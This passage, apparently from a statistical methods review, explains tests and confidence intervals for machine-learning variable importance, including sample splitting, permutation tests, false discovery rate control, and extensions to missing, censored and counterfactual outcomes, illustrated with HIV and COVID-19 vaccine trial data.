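The next table compares the tests' signals in the running example with 1,000 observations, assuming the fitted functions are accurate. The last two tests use half of the observations for training.

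| Statistic | Expected value | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired losses, invalid at zero | 0.19 | 0.029 | 6.6 |
| Losses on separate observations | 0.19 | 0.098 | 1.9 |
| Paired losses with one conditional draw | 0.38 | 0.060 | 6.3 |
| Product of residuals | 0.19 | 0.023 | 8.3 |

Splitting the losses costs far more than setting rows aside for training.

#### A randomization test followed by an interval

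In a randomised experiment, the analyst knows that the features are independent. Zhang and Gao (2026), in *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability*, use this to get an exact test. Their measure equals the total Sobol index divided by the variance of $Y$ when the factors are independent and the noise is additive. If it is zero, changing the factor would not change anyone's outcome. The analyst can therefore shuffle the factor's column, recompute the whole estimate, including any model fitting, and repeat. With $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

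$$\frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled estimates at least as large as the real one}}{1 + B}.$$

Zhang and Gao then combine the test with an interval. They report the single value zero if the test does not reject at the 5 per cent level, and the usual 95 per cent interval if it does. They don't need to divide the 5 per cent between the two steps, because when the importance is zero, the procedure misses the true value only if the test rejects. When the importance is a fixed positive number, the test almost always rejects in large samples, so they almost always report the usual interval.

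This argument does not cover small positive importances. If the test has 50 per cent power, the procedure wrongly reports zero for half of the datasets, so coverage is at most 50 per cent. Zhang and Gao mention a safer version that reports every value from zero upwards when the test does not reject. It is less informative but doesn't depend on the test's power.

The method has been applied to an experiment in which 1,396 Americans each saw five pairs of hypothetical immigrants with randomly selected attributes and chose one immigrant from each pair. Language, job experience, job plans, previous trips, education and profession, and origin and reason for applying all have significant importance, but gender does not. Each respondent contributes ten profiles, so the analysis shuffles attributes within respondents. The full rules for assigning attributes were unavailable, and the tests are exact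 only if the shuffles match those rules.

### Simulations and two medical datasets

Williamson and colleagues test sample splitting on simulated data with four independent normal features. The outcome is 1 with probability $\Phi(2.5X_1 + 3.5X_2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, so $X_3$ and $X_4$ have zero importance. They use 1,000 datasets at each sample size from 100 to 4,000 and fit probit regression, additive models, random forests and an ensemble. With cross-fitting, the test of $X_3$ has the nominal type I error rate for every algorithm. Without cross-fitting, the test rejects too often. The test of $X_2$ has high power at every sample size.

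They also apply the split test to 611 HIV-1 viruses to find which parts of the virus's outer protein determine whether VRC01, an antibody that neutralises many HIV-1 variants, can neutralise the virus in the laboratory. The protein has thousands of amino acid features, and two large prevention trials of the antibody needed a shortlist. The outcome is whether a moderate concentration of VRC01 neutralises half of the virus. The analysis measures the importance of 13 groups of features by AUC and by accuracy. These five groups are the most important under both measures, and the p-values are for AUC.

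| Feature group | p-value |
|---|---|
| Sites that bind CD4, the receptor HIV uses to enter cells | $7.0 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Sites that VRC01 binds | $8.1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Sites with enough exposed surface | $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Sites that vary together with the VRC01 binding sites | $4.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Sites where sugars attach | $8.1 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The top group's ranking is consistent with laboratory experiments in which changes at CD4 binding sites altered the virus's sensitivity to VRC01. Measuring importance by accuracy gives a similar ranking, but the importances and p-values differ greatly between the two measures.

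Reyero Lobo and colleagues reach a much less favourable conclusion. They simulate a linear outcome with 100 normally distributed features, 25 of them relevant, and a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring features. The split test has little power and needs large samples to control its type I error. The other procedures, which use a margin of order $1/n$, keep the error at 5 per cent, and conditional permutation importance with a single draw has the most power. On a breast cancer dataset with one artificial useless feature, the margin of order $1/n$ is too conservative to yield any discoveries. The Wilcoxon test identifies some of the real features while controlling the error on the artificial one.

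These results are compatible because the signals differ greatly in strength. In Williamson and colleagues' simulation, removing $X_2$ lowers accuracy from 0.93 to 0.69. With 500 observations, this drop is about seven split standard errors. In the 100-feature simulation, 25 relevant features share the signal, and the neighbours of a typical feature explain 53 per cent of its variance. Its index is therefore less than half its squared coefficient, while the split standard error still includes all the noise in the outcome.

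The HIV-1 analysis has a different advantage because each feature group only has to improve on the geographic region where the virus came from, not on the other 12 groups. The full model contains one group and the region, and the reduced model contains only the region. The sites that vary with the VRC01 binding sites can therefore have a tiny p-value even if they add no predictive information beyond the binding sites. In the breast cancer data, each feature has to improve on all the others, even though some of them, such as the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, nearly determine one another.

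The difference in type I error probably comes from the number of features. The split standard error accounts for noise in the test rows but not for errors in the fitted models, which are larger with 100 features than with four. Williamson and colleagues found that many useless features increased bias and reduced coverage in small samples, and that both problems shrank with more data. The low coverage of the random forest's split intervals in Zhao and Williamson's 60-feature simulation also supports this explanation.

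Sample splitting is therefore reasonable for a few strong features or groups. For many weak or correlated features, conditional draws are more promising if the analyst can model the features well. Conditional draws have an advantage in the 100-feature comparison because its features are normally distributed, which makes the sampler easy to fit.

### Thresholds above zero

With enough data, a test of whether importance is exactly zero will detect importances too small to matter. Williamson and colleagues therefore also test whether the importance exceeds a threshold $\beta$ that the analyst chooses in advance. The test subtracts $\beta$ from the estimate before dividing by the standard error. In vimp, the threshold is the argument *delta*, which is zero by default.

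They argue that this test still needs sample splitting because the null hypothesis includes zero importance. This seems too cautious for a fixed positive threshold $\beta$. If the importance is zero, the paired estimate approaches zero, which is below $\beta$, so the test almost never rejects in large samples. The type I error is highest when the importance equals $\beta$, where the paired estimate has its usual normal limit.

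For a threshold of 0.10 in the running example, the estimate exceeds the threshold by 0.09 on average. This is 3.1 paired standard errors but only 0.9 split standard errors, so the paired test has power of 93 per cent and the split test 23 per cent. An analyst who can specify the smallest importance worth knowing about can therefore avoid most of the loss of power that comes with testing for zero. The regressions must still be accurate enough that fitting errors are small compared with the standard error.

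### Many features at once

If an analyst tests 100 useless features at the 5 per cent level, about five will appear important. The Bonferroni method multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false positive. The five HIV-1 groups remain significant by a wide margin after this correction, since $13 \times 8.1 \times 10^{-6}$ is about 0.0001. With hundreds of features, the method can miss too many important ones, so many analysts instead control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of useless features among those they select.

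The standard way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*, from October 2026, shows that the procedure works poorly with split LOCO tests. If every test splits the rows in the same way, all useless features get nearly the same importance estimate, which is the average loss on one half minus the average loss on the other. An unlucky split then makes them all look important at once.

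In a simulation with 250 features, 25 of them relevant, this procedure had average power of 16.2 per cent and a false discovery rate of 14.6 per cent, below the target of 20 per cent. But most runs selected nothing, and the others selected almost everything. When all 250 features are selected, 90 per cent of the selections are false, so selecting everything in 16.2 per cent of runs and nothing in the rest would produce both averages. The false discovery rate looks acceptable even though no single run gives a useful selection.

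The paper's own method, MAS, avoids p-values and fits only the full model:

1. Fit the model with cross-fitting, after standardising the features.
2. For each feature, divide each held-out fold into two random halves, with a new division for every feature.
3. On one half, replace the feature with the constant 1.645 and compute the loss. Subtract the loss on the unaltered other half.
4. Average over the folds and multiply by the model's average loss with the constant in place, which is larger for relevant features.
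5. Select features whose score is at least $t$, where $t$ is the smallest threshold at which the number of scores below $-t$ is at most 20 per cent of the number above $t$.

The last step works because the scores of useless features are roughly symmetric around zero. If three features score below $-t$, about three useless features should score above $t$. If 20 features score above $t$ in total, the estimated share of false discoveries is 3/20, or 15 per cent. The separate divisions in step 2 make the scores nearly uncorrelated, because the noise in a useless feature's score comes almost entirely from the division.

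The next table gives results for the 250-feature simulation, which has a linear outcome, 400 observations, a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours and a target rate of 20 per cent.

| Method | False discovery rate | Power | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAS | 19.3% | 65.5% | 4.2 |
| MAS with LOCO scores and no weighting | 6.9% | 1.2% | 478.4 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg with LOCO p-values | 14.6% | 16.2% | 477.6 |
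| Knockoffs | 4.4% | 55.1% | 2.7 |

The weak LOCO result supports the criticism by Reyero Lobo and colleagues. Each relevant feature has a coefficient of 0.4 and a total Sobol index of about 0.075, but the split standard error is at least 0.14. MAS does better partly because it measures a different quantity. In a linear model, replacing a standardised feature with 1.645 gives an importance of $3.7\beta^2$, where $\beta$ is the feature's coefficient. Correlation does not reduce this importance.

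MAS had less power than knockoffs in a test with 300 features, a fifth of them relevant, and 1,000 observations: 59.3 per cent against 96.4 per cent. When the features had heavy tails and a correlation of 0.6 within groups of five, the false discovery rate of knockoffs rose to 29.5 per cent because the method generated knockoffs as if the features were normally distributed. MAS with an ensemble of algorithms had a rate of 20.4 per cent and similar power. The conditional predictive impact also depends on knockoffs, so it is open to the same kind of error.

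The proof for MAS requires that the number of strong signals grow with the number of features and that the scores be close to their limiting normal distributions for all features at once. The model must also predict well when the feature is set to a constant, which can place rows far from the data. A larger constant increases power but also magnifies the model's errors on those rows. With a constant of 2.33, the false discovery rate reached 22.5 per cent in the hardest setting. None of the reported simulations has correlations near 0.9, where such errors are most likely.

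On HIV-1 samples with measured resistance to seven protease inhibitors, MAS and knockoffs controlled false discoveries better than two methods designed for linear models. The benchmark was a list of mutations that earlier researchers had linked to treatment. MAS had similar power to knockoffs and varied less between drugs. All but one of these methods involve random splits or draws, so the comparison repeated each of them 100 times.

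### Plain permutation importance

Reyero Lobo and colleagues write in *A Principled Approach* that plain permutation importance has "no fully valid available test". Such a test would be useful because, as they also show, the population importance is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant given the others, provided the outcome is a function of the features plus independent noise. This result contradicts a common view, which Ewald and colleagues share, that shuffling a feature without regard to the others can detect only whether it is associated with the outcome overall.

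As evidence, they cite the false positives that Chamma and colleagues found with a t-test after plain shuffling. They attribute these to the vanishing influence function, but the least-squares example suggests a different cause. Let $Y = X_2 + \varepsilon$ again, with a correlation of 0.9 between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and use half of the data for training and half for testing. With one shuffle, a one-sided 5 per cent t-test for $X_1$ rejects in about a third of datasets, however large they are. With exact conditional draws, it rejects in 5 per cent. The variance vanishes at the same rate in both cases, but plain shuffling gives $X_1$ a positive importance on average, and this bias shrinks only as fast as the standard error.

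The statement is true of that t-test but too broad as a claim about the measure. If the feature is independent of the others, shuffling its column and refitting the model each time gives an exact test, as in the method of Zhang and Gao. If the features are correlated, an analyst can compute the shuffled loss and the original loss on separate observations. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* includes this version of MAS, which uses shuffled values instead of a constant. In 12 linear settings with a target false discovery rate of 20 per cent, this version's rate stayed between 8.7 and 19.2 per cent. According to the same paper, earlier permutation tests have no rigorous guarantee.

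The split version is valid in large samples if the fitted model converges to the true regression function faster than $n^{-1/4}$ on both the real and the shuffled rows. Shah and Peters' theorem implies that no useful test is valid without some assumption of this kind, but this one is hard to defend for flexible models and strongly correlated features. If a forest's predictions keep depending on a useless feature at combinations of feature values that occur only in the shuffled rows, even the split test will reject the hypothesis of zero importance once there are enough test data.

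## Importance with missing, censored or counterfactual outcomes

The intervals and tests described so far require an outcome for every observation. Medical data often lack some outcomes: patients miss their final visit, trials end before most participants fall ill, and nobody receives both the vaccine and the placebo. An analyst can still estimate importance from such data, but must estimate extra nuisance functions and make assumptions that the data can't fully confirm.

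### Accuracy when some outcomes are missing

Suppose half of a clinic's patients live nearby and half live far away. A blood test raises a classifier's accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8 for distant patients and leaves it at 0.9 for nearby ones, so the test's importance is 0.10. The clinic records the outcome for 80 per cent of nearby patients but only 20 per cent of distant ones. Distant patients then make up a fifth of the recorded outcomes, and an analyst who drops patients without a recorded outcome gets an importance of 0.04.

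Williamson and colleagues correct for this under two assumptions. Outcomes must be *missing at random*, which means that among patients with the same features, whether the clinic records the outcome is unrelated to what the outcome is. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of having their outcome recorded (*positivity*). An analyst can look for groups with few recorded outcomes, but checking whether outcomes are missing at random would require the missing outcomes.

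Let $R$ be 1 if the clinic recorded the outcome and 0 otherwise, and let $e(x)$ be the probability of a recorded outcome for a patient with features $x$. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the classifier $f$ is right for such a patient, and $V$ its overall accuracy. The influence function is

$$\frac{R}{e(X)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{Y = f(X)\} - q(X)\Big] + q(X) - V.$$

The term $q(X) - V$ is the difference between this patient's chance of a correct prediction and the average, and the analyst can estimate it for everyone. The bracket is the difference between the actual result, 1 or 0, and that chance. It contributes only for patients with recorded outcomes, and the inverse-probability weight $1/e$ compensates for the missing ones. A distant patient with a recorded outcome has a weight of 5 and so also represents four patients whose outcomes are missing.

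For the classifier without $X_j$, the analyst replaces $f$ with $f_{-j}$ and recomputes $q$. Both $e$ and $q$ still use all the features, because $X_j$ may affect who has a recorded outcome. For the same reason, the analyst should estimate $m_{-j}$ by regressing the fitted probabilities $\hat m(X)$ on $X_{-j}$ for all patients. Regressing only the recorded outcomes on $X_{-j}$ would average over the wrong mix of $X_j$ values.

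The weights also widen the interval. With 1,000 patients, the standard error of the full classifier's accuracy is 0.011 if all outcomes are known and 0.021 in the example. If the clinic recorded outcomes for only 2 per cent of distant patients, the standard error would be 0.064. Positivity would still hold, but the estimate would depend heavily on about ten distant patients.

### The correction and the product of two errors

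With complete data, no correction was necessary, because small errors in $\hat m$ reduce accuracy only in proportion to their square. With missing outcomes, the plug-in estimate is the average of $\hat q(X)$ over all patients, and errors in $\hat q$ affect it directly. Suppose $\hat m$ is too cautious and gives distant patients a 0.7 chance of a correct prediction instead of 0.8. The classifier makes exactly the same decisions, but its estimated accuracy for these patients falls by 0.10. The one-step correction adds the average of the weighted bracket. For a fixed classifier, the expected error that remains is

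$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{e(X)}{\hat e(X)} - 1\right)\big(q(X) - \hat q(X)\big)\right].$$

Suppose the analyst also overestimates the chance of a recorded outcome, at 0.25 instead of 0.20. The estimates for distant patients are then:

| Estimator | Accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, using only $\hat q$ | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Weighting, using only $\hat e$ | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| Plug-in with correction | 0.78 | −0.02 |

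The error of the corrected estimate is the product of the errors in $\hat q$ and $\hat e$, so it is small if either of them is small. For a valid interval, the product must shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$. For example, if the error in $\hat q$ shrinks as $n^{-0.3}$, the error in $\hat e$ can shrink as slowly as $n^{-0.21}$. If investigators chose at random whose samples to analyse, they know $e$, so the product is zero.

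Both $\hat m$ and $\hat m_{-j}$ must still converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$, because a poor classifier has lower accuracy than the best one, and knowing who has missing outcomes doesn't change that. Since $\hat q$ comes from $\hat m$ here, the offsetting works mainly in one direction. A good outcome regression can make up for a slowly converging $\hat e$, but even a perfect $\hat e$ can't make up for a slowly converging outcome regression.

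Williamson and colleagues do not use this estimator in their HIV-1 analysis. The prevention trials had identified the antibody concentration that neutralises 80 per cent of a virus as a possible marker of protection. Many viruses in the dataset lacked that measurement, so the analysis used the 50 per cent concentration instead.

### Time until an event

In survival analysis, the outcome is the time $T$ until an event such as an infection. For some participants, follow-up ends first, at a *censoring* time $C$, and the analyst knows only that the event had not happened by then. *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (Wolock, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) extends the population approach to such data and gives four examples of predictiveness measures, each with a time limit $\tau$.

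| Measure | Definition | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at $\tau$ | Chance that a person with an event by $\tau$ has a higher risk score than a person without one | Probability of an event by $\tau$ |
| Brier score at $\tau$ | Mean squared error of the predicted probability of an event by $\tau$ | Probability of an event by $\tau$ |
| Restricted survival time | Mean squared error in predicting $T$, with later times counted as $\tau$ | Mean of the restricted time |
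| C-index | Chance that the person whose event comes first has the higher risk score, if that event is by $\tau$ | No general formula |

The assumptions have the same form as before. Event times and censoring times must be independent among people with the same features, and everyone must have some chance of remaining in follow-up beyond $\tau$. The data must therefore include any feature that influences censoring, even if nobody is interested in its importance.

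There are two new nuisance functions, the event-time and censoring distributions given the features. Let $S(t \mid x)$ be the probability of no event by time $t$, and $G(t \mid x)$ the probability of no censoring before $t$. The analyst needs both at all times up to $\tau$, even for a measure that concerns only $\tau$, because a person who leaves early still provides partial information.

The correction replaces the unknown indicator of an event by $\tau$ with

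$$\tilde D = 1 - S(\tau \mid x) + S(\tau \mid x)\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{\text{event seen at } y \le \tau\}}{S(y \mid x)\,G(y \mid x)} - \int_0^{\min(y,\tau)} \frac{\lambda(u \mid x)\,du}{S(u \mid x)\,G(u \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y$ is the length of follow-up and $\lambda$ is the rate of events among people who have not yet had one. Without censoring, this is exactly 1 for people with an event by $\tau$ and 0 for everyone else. Now suppose that events and censoring both occur at a constant rate of one per year and $\tau$ is half a year. A person with an event at 0.3 years gets the value 1.25, a person censored at 0.3 years gets 0.14, and a person still in follow-up at half a year gets $-0.13$. Single values can lie outside the range from 0 to 1, but their average is correct.

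For the Brier score, the corrected squared error of a predicted risk $r$ is $r^2 + (1 - 2r)\tilde D$, and the importance is the average difference between this error without and with the feature. AUC and the C-index compare pairs of people, so Wolock and colleagues first correct the estimated joint distribution of features and event times, and then compute the measure from it. The cross-fitted procedure is:

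1. On the training folds, fit the event-time distribution, the censoring distribution and the predictor that uses all the features.
2. Regress that predictor's values on the remaining features to get the predictor without $X_j$.
3. On the held-out fold, compute the corrected joint distribution and use it to score both predictors.
4. Combine the folds, subtract one score from the other, and compute the standard error from the estimated influence functions.

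If the importance may be zero, the two scores must come from separate observations, as in the split test of the previous section.

#### What double robustness covers

Here too, the main remaining error is the product of the errors in the censoring distribution and the event rate. If the predictors converge to the best ones, the estimate converges to the true importance as long as one of the two distributions is right at each time for each kind of person. The interval also requires both distributions to converge to the truth and the product of their errors to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$. The predictors must again converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$, and the product of their error and the error in the correction must also shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$.

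For the C-index, Wolock and colleagues find the predictor by maximising a smoothed version of it with gradient boosting. The confidence interval requires that errors in this predictor affect the importance estimate only through their squares, which they have not proved. For some distributions, no score can rank every pair of people correctly.

### Simulated survival data and an HIV vaccine trial

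The main simulation has 25 normal features, of which five affect the event time:

$$\log T = 0.5X_1 - 0.3X_2 + 0.1X_1X_2 - 0.1X_3X_4 + 0.1X_1X_5 + \varepsilon.$$

Censoring depends on $X_1$ and $X_2$ and affects half the observations. $X_6$ has no effect of its own but is correlated with $X_1$ at 0.7. These are the true importances, with $\tau = 0.5$ for AUC and the Brier score and 0.9 for the C-index.

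| Features removed | AUC | Brier score | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.051 | 0.011 | 0.042 |
| $X_6$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1$ and $X_6$ | 0.116 | 0.021 | 0.095 |

With uncorrelated features, $X_1$ alone has an AUC importance of 0.117, so the correlation more than halves its importance.

Wolock and colleagues generate 500 datasets at each of five sample sizes from 500 to 1,500, and fit the nuisance functions with random survival forests or one of two ensembles. With cross-fitting, the coverage of nominal 95 per cent intervals for the AUC importances approaches 95 per cent as the sample grows, and the test of $X_6$ has a type I error rate near 5 per cent. Without cross-fitting, coverage is somewhat too low for the ensembles and far too low for the forests. With 500 datasets, coverage estimates near 95 per cent have a standard error of about one percentage point. Results are similar for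 censoring rates between 30 and 70 per cent.

They also test double robustness by replacing one of the two distributions with an arbitrary curve that is the same for everyone. The estimated AUC importance of $X_1$ still converges to the true value when the censoring distribution is wrong. When the event-time distribution is wrong, it converges to the true value only if the analyst also fits the predictor by a doubly robust method, which regresses values like $\tilde D$ on the features. Correcting the AUC instead of the joint distribution leaves a bias that more data does not remove. The experiment measures bias and variance but not coverage, so it is not evidence that the intervals keep their coverage under such errors.

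Wolock and colleagues apply their method to HVTN 702, a trial of an HIV vaccine in South Africa. They analyse 5,384 participants, about 5 per cent of whom acquired HIV. The vaccine had no effect, so they pool the two arms. They estimate how much each group of features improves the prediction of infection over geographic region alone, and they combine p-values from ten random splits so that the result depends less on any one split.

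Sex is the most important feature, with p-values for AUC of 0.005, 0.012 and 0.004 at 18, 24 and 30 months. Women acquired HIV at a rate of 4.3 per 100 person-years and men at 1.3. Among men, sexual behaviour has a p-value of 0.034 at 18 months, but this is weak evidence because it comes from 37 infections and is one of 20 tests. No feature group is significant among women.

The censoring assumption is fairly plausible, since most censoring happened because the trial stopped early and only about 7 per cent of participants dropped out. Positivity is more of a concern because only 13 per cent of participants were still at risk at 30 months, so infections observed near that time have weights of about seven.

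### Differences in treatment effects

For a person who receives a treatment, we observe the outcome $Y(1)$ but not $Y(0)$, the outcome without it. Williamson and colleagues include one measure for this situation, the average outcome if everyone followed the best rule for assigning treatment. A feature's importance is the drop in that average when the rule can't use the feature. The influence function has the same form as for missing outcomes, with people whose actual treatment matches the rule taking the place of people with recorded outcomes. But if a drug helps everyone, and some people much more than others, the best rule treats everyone, so the features that predict the size of the benefit have zero importance.

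Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, study the effect itself, $\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x]$. They define importance as a function of a person's features, in three versions:

- *Leave-one-out* is $\theta(x)$ minus the average effect among people with the same values of all the other features.
- *Keep-one-in* is the average effect among people with the same $X_j$, minus the average effect in the population.
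- *Shapley* is the Shapley value of $X_j$, with the average effect given a set of features as that set's score.

Suppose the treatment effect is $\theta(x) = x_1 + x_2$ and the features have a correlation of 0.9. For a person with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the leave-one-out importance of $X_1$ is 0.1, because $X_2$ predicts most of the effect. The keep-one-in importance is 1.9 and the Shapley value is 1. For a person with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, all three values are 1.9. The mean square of the leave-one-out importance over the population is 0.19, which is the total Sobol index of $X_1$ when the treatment effect is the outcome.

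#### A test for the whole function

That mean square has the usual problem at zero, because the derivative of a square is zero there. The function itself can be positive or negative, and its estimate still has ordinary random variation even when the true function is zero everywhere. Morzywołek and colleagues therefore test the function directly, without splitting the losses.

The importance function $\gamma(x)$ is too hard to estimate at a single point with $1/\sqrt n$ precision, so it is first smoothed to $\mathbb{E}[K(x, X)\,\gamma(X)]$, where the *kernel* $K(x, X)$ is large for people whose features are close to $x$. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the smoothed function is zero everywhere only if the original is too.

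For each person, the analyst computes an estimated effect with a correction:

$$\hat D_i = \hat\mu_1(X_i) - \hat\mu_0(X_i) \pm \frac{Y_i - \hat\mu_{A_i}(X_i)}{\hat e_{A_i}(X_i)}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ are the outcome regressions with and without treatment, $A_i$ is the treatment received, and $\hat e_{A_i}$ is the estimated probability of receiving it. The sign is plus for treated people and minus for the others. For the leave-one-out measure, the estimator simplifies to

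$$\hat\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\hat D_i - \hat\theta_{-j}(X_{i,-j})\big)\big(K(x, X_i) - \hat\kappa(x, X_{i,-j})\big),$$

where $\hat\theta_{-j}$ and $\hat\kappa$ are the averages of the effect and the kernel given the other features. This is an average product of residuals, like the projected covariance measure, but with a whole family of functions in place of one. The test rejects zero importance if the overall size of $\hat\gamma$ exceeds a bootstrap threshold, which requires no refitting of models. The method also works for ordinary prediction if $Y_i$ replaces $\hat D_i$.

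The method makes two assumptions. *No unmeasured confounding* means that, among people with the same features, treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. *Positivity* means that everyone has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. Two products of errors must also shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$. The first is the error in the estimated treatment probability times the error in the outcome regressions, and the second is the error in $\hat\theta_{-j}$ times the error in $\hat\kappa$. No single error has to meet a rate condition by itself here, because the target does not depend on how well a fitted predictor performs. In a randomised trial the first product is zero, because the treatment probabilities are known.

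#### Simulations and a COVID-19 vaccine trial

The main experiment has five features with correlations of 0, 0.4 or 0.8, and the effect is

$$\beta h(X_1) + 0.2\big(X_2^2 + X_3 - 2X_3X_4 + 4X_5\big),$$

where $h(X_1)$ is either $X_1$ or the rapidly oscillating $\sin(5\pi X_1)$. Morzywołek and colleagues generate 1,000 datasets at each sample size from 250 to 2,000. With $\beta = 0$, the leave-one-out test controls the type I error at every correlation. Power is low in small samples and improves substantially with more data. Under correlation, $\beta = 0$ is not a true null for the other two measures, but a further experiment with three features shows that their tests control the error as well.

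An earlier leave-one-out method by Hines and colleagues rejected true nulls too often at these sample sizes. It had less power against the smooth effect but more against the oscillating one. The smoothing probably explains the second result, because a Gaussian kernel whose standard deviation is half the wavelength reduces a wave to less than 1 per cent of its original height. The smoothed function is not exactly zero, but detecting it can take a lot of data.

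Morzywołek and colleagues apply the method to 597 previously infected people in a COVID-19 vaccine trial. The outcome is the level of neutralising antibodies against the Omicron BA.1 strain at day 43. Two of the six features are significant under some of the measures. The p-values in the table are adjusted for testing six features.

| Measure | Country | BA.1 antibodies before vaccination |
|---|---|---|
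| Keep-one-in | below 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Shapley | 0.017 | 0.050 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.51 | 0.51 |

People with few antibodies at the start gained more from the vaccine. The estimated effect was largest in Ghana and the United States and smallest in Japan, Kenya and Mexico, where the placebo group already had higher levels, possibly from earlier Omicron infections. Country and starting antibodies therefore carry some of the same information, which may be why neither is significant given the other features.

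The analysis includes only people who received both assigned doses without major protocol violations and had complete data. Randomisation does not prevent bias from this selection. The results are also valid only if, among people with the same features, those who dropped out or had missing measurements would have responded to the vaccine in the same way as those who remained.
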